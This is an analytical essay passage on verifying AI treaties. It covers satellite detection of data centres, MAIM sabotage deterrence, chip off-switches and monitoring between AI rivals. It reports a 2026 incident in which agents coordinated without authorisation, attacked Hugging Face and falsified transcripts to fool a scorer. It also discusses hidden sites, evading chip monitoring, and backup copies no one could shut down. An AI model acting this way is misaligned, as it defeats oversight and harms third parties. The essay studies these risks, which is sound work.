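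Some of the clues come from records that don't match. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. It is unclear whether the other 50,000 went to China. Customs figures also disagree. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

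Sales records can identify who owns chips without showing where they are, and photographs of a building often don't show who is using it. A Chinese company can also legally rent many chips in other countries, which Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out. In 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* described its title question as unanswered, even though both governments have good reason to study it.

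### How small a site could hide?

Early studies by Baker and by Wasil and colleagues (*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements*, 2024) examined which arms control methods might work for AI. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *Verification Methods* covered satellites, aircraft, power monitoring, whistleblowers and inspections. Later researchers have tried to establish how small a data centre can be before each method fails.

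Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, consider sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide and think intelligence services could probably locate sites of about 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten arrive at a similar limit for satellites. They cite a test in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts from images but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and an intelligence service may have better methods than any in the public literature.

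How much the limit matters depends on what a treaty forbids. Proposed treaties would cap the total number of calculations in a training run, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The times in this table are for chips running at an assumed 40 per cent of their theoretical top speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | 3.5 hours | 5 months |
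| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers on an oddly small building | 1.5 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital | 15 days | 40 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning | 5 months | 400 years |

Satellites could help greatly in enforcing the loosest cap, because a site small enough to escape them would need years to exceed it. They would be nearly useless for enforcing the strictest cap, which a single container could exceed in five months. Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for a dangerous model, so a treaty would have to lower its cap over time, and enforcing it would depend on finding smaller and smaller sites.

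These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide sites. If a state did try, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes Horinger. One suggested hiding place is under the sea. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague (2026) writes that nobody knows whether this would work at the scale needed to train the most advanced models, and that nobody has seriously investigated how easily such a site could be detected by its heat or sound, or with cameras.

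Finding nothing is much less reassuring when sensors often miss their targets. In the earlier surprise-attack example, sensors that would detect 95 per cent of real preparations could lower a government's estimate of the danger from 0.1 per cent to 0.005 per cent when they found nothing. If the danger is instead a secret AI project, and the sensors would detect only 50 per cent of such projects, finding nothing lowers the same 0.1 per cent estimate only to about 0.05 per cent.

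Later proposals therefore use satellites mainly to choose which sites to examine more closely. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect satellite images to help most when inspectors can visit suspicious sites. For AI development spread over small sites, they put more hope in whistleblowers and records that track each chip from the factory.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

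Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, made observation part of a theory of deterrence. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would threaten the survival of every other state. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, by corrupting its training, hacking its cooling systems or, in the worst case, bombing its data centres. A state that expected this would have little reason to try for dominance. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear stalemate known as mutual assured destruction.

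A nuclear power deters by promising to retaliate, so it has to recognise an attack on itself, whereas under MAIM a government has to recognise that a rival's research is going dangerously well, early enough to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to learn this at first by spying, for example by breaking into researchers' phones and workplace chats. They hope that the threat of sabotage will later persuade states to accept inspections, and they compare this mutual observation to Open Skies, whose flights they say showed that neither side was hiding missile deployments. They overstate what the flights could show, because hosts knew days in advance that a flight was coming and could refuse it when they had most to hide.

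MAIM could also add to the pressure to hide or strike. If looking advanced invites sabotage, a state has good reason to look less advanced than it is. Burying a data centre could protect it, but MAIM's proponents estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars. They want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, so that every large project stays open to attack. During the Cold War, submarines made it less dangerous for a country to let its rival photograph its silos, but a large AI project under MAIM would have no such protection.

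### Arnold's objections

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that states would often misread each other's progress. Chips and data centres are poor proxies for it, because better algorithms and more efficient use of data can matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had built much more cheaply than leading American models, and senior US officials said they were surprised. This is good evidence that a government can misjudge a competitor while watching its hardware, but weaker evidence that a state could gain a decisive lead without large data centres, since R1 only roughly matched the American models.

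Arnold's second concern is that a laboratory might make a breakthrough and put it to use too quickly for any rival to get a clear picture of it. In 1968, satellite film of Soviet troops around Czechoslovakia arrived too late, even though the build-up was large and took place outdoors, and a software breakthrough might involve no outdoor activity for a satellite to photograph.

Arnold also expects development to be widely dispersed, with at least a dozen American laboratories to watch, some working at several sites. So far, research has been more dispersed than computing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the biggest projects have become easier to see. But a decisive idea could come from a smaller site. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that chips and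 data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that the research needs relatively few chips.

The last objection is that espionage can itself cause a conflict. A spy who copies a laboratory's files to judge its progress has also stolen the means to catch up, and the victim cannot know which the spy intended. States may also plant false information to appear further behind than they are. Cold War experience supports Arnold's objection. Moscow came to tolerate satellites, which never entered its territory, but a U-2 flight through its airspace led to the collapse of a summit. Hacking a laboratory is closer to the U-2 flight because it means breaking into a rival's systems.

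Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistakes this for an attempt to build superintelligence, and sabotages it. In another, American spies miss a powerful new model design and China reaches superintelligence first.

### Is poor visibility MAIM's fault?

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they attribute this risk to the race for superintelligence rather than to MAIM. They argue that frightened states would consider sabotage even if the term MAIM did not exist, and that MAIM would at least encourage them to discuss which activities they would not tolerate, start with milder measures and develop verification methods.

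This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks rejecting MAIM would remove the danger, but it doesn't show that governments could see enough to make MAIM work. Hendrycks and Khoja also want international norms to become more accepting of sabotage in self-defence. If governments can't reliably tell a dangerous project from a cloud service, such norms would make it easier to act on a false alarm.

They say that most projections give rivals months or years to respond to what they call recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help until they produce superintelligence. But a rival can respond only once it notices the process, and a data centre running AI researchers looks the same from orbit as one running chatbots. If recursion took a year and spies needed nine months to confirm it, the rival would have three months to decide, warn and act. American satellites needed several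 years to find the radar at Krasnoyarsk, even though it was enormous and stood in the open.

The reply's most promising argument is that verification could follow deterrence, because states will not accept inspections without a strong reason. The Cold War offers some support, since unilateral observation came before the 1972 agreements. But by 1972 each side could already photograph the launchers that the agreements limited. AI rivals can photograph each other's buildings, but not the activity inside that Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter. Until inspectors can get in, governments would have to rely on spies for the evidence behind their threats of sabotage. Arnold's objections therefore still seem to apply to the early years of MAIM, when it would be most likely to go wrong.

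### AI-run institutions and AI software

All these works concern states and the developers they might watch. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats AI systems that escape human control as a threat, but the parties to MAIM are states. None of the works examines AI systems that monitor one another as rivals, so applying the findings to such systems is an inference.

A company run by AI systems would still need buildings, a substation, cooling equipment and a supplier of chips. A rival could probably buy the same satellite images as Epoch AI and estimate the company's power capacity with similar errors. The images would not show the company's plans, just as American satellite images did not show the Soviet government's. The rival might also lose one of its best sources of information, because a company run by AI could employ very few people and so have fewer potential whistleblowers and informants.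 The later verification proposals rely on these people most where satellites fail.

AI software is much harder to watch because it can be copied and moved. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about a terabyte at one byte each, so it would fit on an ordinary disk. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to run it, so the shipping container in the table could run six copies. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would monitor clusters of about 16 H100s or more. That threshold is roughly right for catching a single copy, but clusters that small are far below what satellites can detect.

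The software could also run on rented machines. Epoch AI often cannot find out who uses a data centre, or how much of it each user occupies, because rental agreements are frequently secret. Two AI rivals might rent space in the same building. Satellite images would then show one set of cooling fans serving both, and an attack on the cooling system would stop both rivals' computing there.

A copy of an AI system on a disk can do nothing until it has chips to run on, so the supply of chips limits how much AI systems can do. An accurate count of the world's chips would show how much computing all AI systems could do together, but not how that computing was divided among them.

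Cold War rivals could count each other's missile submarines in port even though they could not find them at sea. Copies of an AI system might be as hard to find as submarines at sea, and if some survived an attack and could be restarted, the system would have less reason to strike first. But rivals would have no equivalent of a port where they could count the copies, so a frightened rival might overestimate their number, as Washington did with Soviet missiles before 1961.

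## Could AI systems accept monitoring and leave it undisturbed?

Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show what its chips are calculating. To learn that, AI rivals would have to let monitors or monitoring devices into each other's buildings, and perhaps into the chips. Satellite reconnaissance never required the superpowers to give each other such access. A camera in orbit could not destroy what it photographed, and each side had a fair chance of noticing an attack on its satellites and working out who was responsible. Each side also had weapons that could survive an attack even after being photographed, and only two governments had to agree to leave each other's satellites alone.

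These four conditions probably would not hold between AI rivals. The most detailed proposals concern states, so applying them to competing AI systems is an inference.

### The 1972 promises in a draft AI treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains the full text of a proposed treaty, drafted by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

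Article X repeats the ABM Treaty's bans on interfering with lawfully operated national technical means and on deliberate concealment. It would protect a satellite that photographed the cooling fans at Horinger, and would presumably bar the site's owner from roofing over the fans to hide them. It is much less clear whether the article would protect a government that hacked into a laboratory to look for a secret training run, because lawyers disagree about whether such spying breaks international law.

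The drafters accept that remote sensing would miss some dangerous violations, so they add whistleblower protections and inspections of suspicious sites at 24 hours' notice. Each inspection would need the consensus of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. Read literally, this requirement would let either country block an inspection of its own sites, much as hosts could refuse Open Skies flights.

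A country that blocked an inspection would still risk being attacked. Under Article XII, any member with credible evidence of a forbidden superintelligence project could sabotage the project or, as a last resort, bomb it. The other members would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. Monitors could therefore supply both the evidence for an attack and the list of targets.

### Monitoring with an off switch

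The draft treaty would require continuous monitoring inside declared data centres. The possible methods it lists include inspectors, cameras, power measurements and devices built into the chips. Some of those devices could let the executive council disable the chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. The council could then enforce the treaty quickly and without violence, but a rival that gained control of the mechanism could use it for a first strike.

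In the earlier example, F is the loss from attacking a rival that would have waited. If an off switch reduced F from 30 to 5, the threshold for striking first would fall from 46 to 12.5 per cent. Joint control by the council would offer some protection against one government deciding to use the switch, but none against someone who bypassed the council. Scher and colleagues think current chip technology probably has flaws that would let owners evade remote monitoring. A rival might also find flaws to exploit.

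The threat would be greater for an AI system than for a state. A country whose chips stopped working would still have an army and perhaps nuclear weapons, but an AI system cannot do anything without chips, so it would have good reason to refuse a monitor that a state might accept.

Sensors that measure only power, heat or network traffic are safer to admit, because they need no control over the chips. The host could inspect them first, as Russian specialists inspected foreign aircraft under Open Skies, though a later software update might change what a sensor could do. These sensors would also reveal less. According to Scher and colleagues, it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new AI system than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. Two AI rivals would already exist, so each would mainly want to know whether the other was doing dangerous work, which is harder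 to verify.

### Faults, false records and sabotage

The Soviet Union could cover a silo with a net, but it could not edit the film an American satellite had already shot. A computer's own records are easier to change than that film was.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could exploit software flaws. The agents were not supposed to have contact with one another. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR also found that agents had falsified entries in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only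 on a small scale.

An auditor who picked ten of those transcripts at random would have had a 48 per cent chance of seeing no false entries. With fifty transcripts the chance drops below 3 per cent, provided that the auditor recognises any false entry that appears. These agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and a state trying to fool a rival might try much harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that governments could spend billions of dollars on defeating verification. A monitor would therefore need recording equipment that the monitored system could not alter.

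A monitor may detect interference without showing who intended it. OpenAI, for example, had not told its agents to attack Hugging Face. If a Chinese monitoring station failed after an intrusion by American AI agents, Beijing would have to establish which computers the intrusion came from, who ran the agents and whether anyone had ordered the intrusion. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it was unclear how either government could assure the other that such an incident was not a deliberate attack.

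Time would also be short. The draft treaty gives a country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, which is very fast by diplomatic standards. The OpenAI agents set up their main message board on 8 July, began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July and were mostly inactive by the end of 13 July. A government that complained when the attack began could have received its explanation after the attack had largely stopped.

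### Could backup copies serve as submarines?

Backup copies might protect an AI system much as submarines protected the superpowers' missiles. If a system had 20 copies and a rival had a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, the rival would have a 12 per cent chance of destroying them all. With 100 copies, that chance would fall to about 1 in 38,000.

That calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. Submarines have different crews and patrol different waters, but identical copies share every software flaw, so one attack might disable them all. To deter an attack, a surviving copy also needs chips to run on and some way to harm the attacker. It is also unknown whether an AI system would care about a copy's survival the way a government cares about its country's survival.

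Rivals could not count copies of an AI system on disks, but they might be able to count chips. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory, much as submarines can be counted at the shipyard, and let each rival keep an agreed number in secret places. Nobody seems to have worked out such a scheme, and it would conflict with the draft treaty, which would put even small clusters under monitoring. States could accept that monitoring because their submarines would still deter an attack. An AI rival with all its chips at declared sites would have no equivalent protection.

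A secure reserve would also worry people. If no rival could find an AI system's last copies, the system's developers or a government might not be able to find them either, and so could not shut it down.

### Who would be making the promise?

Two rivals need only one bargain, while a dozen that all fear one another have 66 pairs to reassure. The draft treaty limits this problem by giving most of the power to the United States and China and then recruiting other countries. Scher and colleagues doubt that a deal between those two would be enough, because they expect that, without enforcement elsewhere, the next country would catch up within a couple of years.

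Governments also last longer than AI models. The ABM Treaty bound the United States and Russia for thirty years, long after Nixon and Brezhnev had left office. An AI system's developer may retrain it within months, and its owner may run thousands of copies with different instructions, so a promise by one version might not bind the next. An institution run by AI might keep its promises longer, since companies honor contracts after everyone who signed them has left. But courts enforce those contracts, and rivals powerful enough to ignore the courts would need another reason to comply.

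In principle, an AI system could let a rival examine the program that makes its decisions, which no government can do. Today this would provide little reassurance. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from them how a system would act in unfamiliar situations. A rival with full access to those numbers could also copy the system or search it for weaknesses.

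### Why better monitoring might make agreement harder

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would each declare every training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it, but neither would have to stop training. Each would give up some secrecy in exchange for warning of what the other was building.

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, builds on Coe and Vaynman's transparency-security trade-off. To confirm the size of a training run, monitors might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the work. They could then learn how quickly a country can bring computing power into use, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Like Vaynman, he warns that AI increases this risk because it can combine small clues. A monthly report that a data centre stayed below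 its limit reveals little, but hourly reports might show when a laboratory starts and stops its experiments. The monitored country also has to consider what future AI systems could extract from the data it hands over today.

Daley expects governments that fear spying to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about whether the other side is cheating. Opponents at home can then use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and revives the fear of spying. He gives an example from the debates over a nuclear test ban. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The technique was real, but how well it worked depended on uncertain geology and engineering, and opponents of a ban could assume that conditions would favour cheating.

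Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Monitoring should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Engineers would test how much information a system leaked when someone queried it repeatedly or combined its answers with other sources. He also wants a panel that both sides trust to test claims about possible cheating and publish how uncertain the results are. This would make it harder for opponents to treat every imaginable way of cheating as a fatal flaw.

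He admits that filterability may not work against a hostile state. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but no agreement can control what spies infer from other sources. Experts spent two decades developing monitoring for the nuclear test ban, and there probably won't be that much time for AI.

Each step in Daley's argument is plausible, but he offers no case in which the whole cycle occurred. The superpowers also resolved a similar deadlock when they agreed in START I to exchange missile telemetry. This worked because both governments could accept what the telemetry revealed. AI laboratories may be unable to accept similar disclosures, since details of how they train a model could help a competitor build the same thing.

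One side may also not want the bargain. Daley thinks mutual warning appeals to rivals who expect any lead to be temporary. A government that expected a small lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to help its rival catch up or interfere. The superpowers signed the 1972 agreements when neither could expect to escape retaliation, and an AI race might not produce such a balance.

### Inviting the inspectors in

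AI companies have begun to admit outsiders voluntarily. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR was receiving access similar to an employee's. Six METR researchers have desks, company laptops and internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. They can publish their findings on risks and incidents without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far.

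The transparency-security trade-off applies even to these friendly inspectors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic normally withholds its models' architecture from the evaluators because they may also work for other companies. METR's other researchers cannot see the team's work. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

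OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

METR's investigation of the July incident shows how much the host can control. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which decided the dates they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. But OpenAI also invited them back twice and gave them more than a thousand complete transcripts. METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging other companies from admitting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. It has since called for independent investigations with deeper access,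 which The Decoder reports could take weeks or months.

These arrangements provide practice in deciding what outsiders may see and publish, but they are not monitoring between rivals, because each company chose its evaluators and none was a competitor. If a trusted non-profit cannot see a model's architecture, a Chinese inspector is even less likely to be shown it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

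After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The dialogue was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Nothing the two governments have announced would give either access to the other's data centres.

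The incident channel resembles the hotline of 1963 more than the agreements of 1972. To make it useful, the governments must decide what counts as an incident and who will answer at each end. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Otherwise a government might have nothing to pass on when its rival asked about an intrusion.

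Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations unless a human is involved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports that Washington had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The agreement would be very hard to verify, since a satellite cannot show whether a person or a program gave an order.

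The understanding may also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Some analysts think the dialogue should stay modest. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want experts to exchange methods for testing and controlling AI without bargaining over limits. They blame the failure of the 2024 Geneva talks partly on the mismatch between Washington's technical experts and Beijing's delegation of mainly political and foreign policy officials. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that each country will make its systems safer for its own reasons, but that leaders who know nothing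 about the other side's precautions will assume the worst.

Matt Sheehan thinks a technical conversation can show whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger, though he does not expect officials to believe one another's promises. Such a conversation is better evidence than Khrushchev's 1962 assurance that he knew he could not win a war, because it is hard to discuss safety tests in detail without having worked on them. But a government can understand a danger and still decide to take the risk.

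### Would peace between AI systems be good for people?

A war between powerful AI systems could be disastrous for people even if neither side meant to harm them, because the systems would fight over data centres, electricity and communications that people also need. If monitoring made the systems less afraid of each other, people might be much safer.

AI systems able to reassure one another might also be able to cooperate against people. The danger is greatest if they are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR's investigation showed that unauthorised cooperation among agents can grow quickly, with more than 50 finding the message board within a few hours. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

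These agents came from several OpenAI models, but they were not rivals. Many had received impossible tasks, and they shared an interest in fooling the same scorer. The incident is good evidence that agents can organise without permission, but we can infer little from it about whether they could settle a conflict with one another. A direct test would give agents opposing goals and the ability to damage each other, then compare how often they attacked with and without monitoring.

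Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitoring reduces the chance of a destructive conflict between AI systems from 10 to 4 per cent but raises the chance that they form an alliance against people from 2 to 5 per cent. Monitoring then benefits people only if the alliance would be less than twice as harmful to them as the conflict. The alliance could easily be more harmful than that, since people who survived a war might still control their own future, which a successful takeover would prevent.

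Rivalry may protect people for a time, because an AI system that feared another would have a reason to report its rival's activities. It could also endanger them. Scher and colleagues suggest that a powerful AI system might attack humanity to stop people from building competitors. Monitoring existing systems would do little to remove that motive. The AI system would need some assurance about what people might build next, and limits on training could partly provide it.

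People could run the monitoring, which would provide some of the reassurance with less risk. Each AI system would receive a narrow report, perhaps only that its rival had stayed within an agreed limit on computing, and could not send messages of its own. Daley's filterability would help with a different problem here, because a channel that leaks little about a rival also gives the systems little opportunity to conspire. The supervisors would still need to understand what they were monitoring. METR's investigators had so much material from a few days of activity that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.
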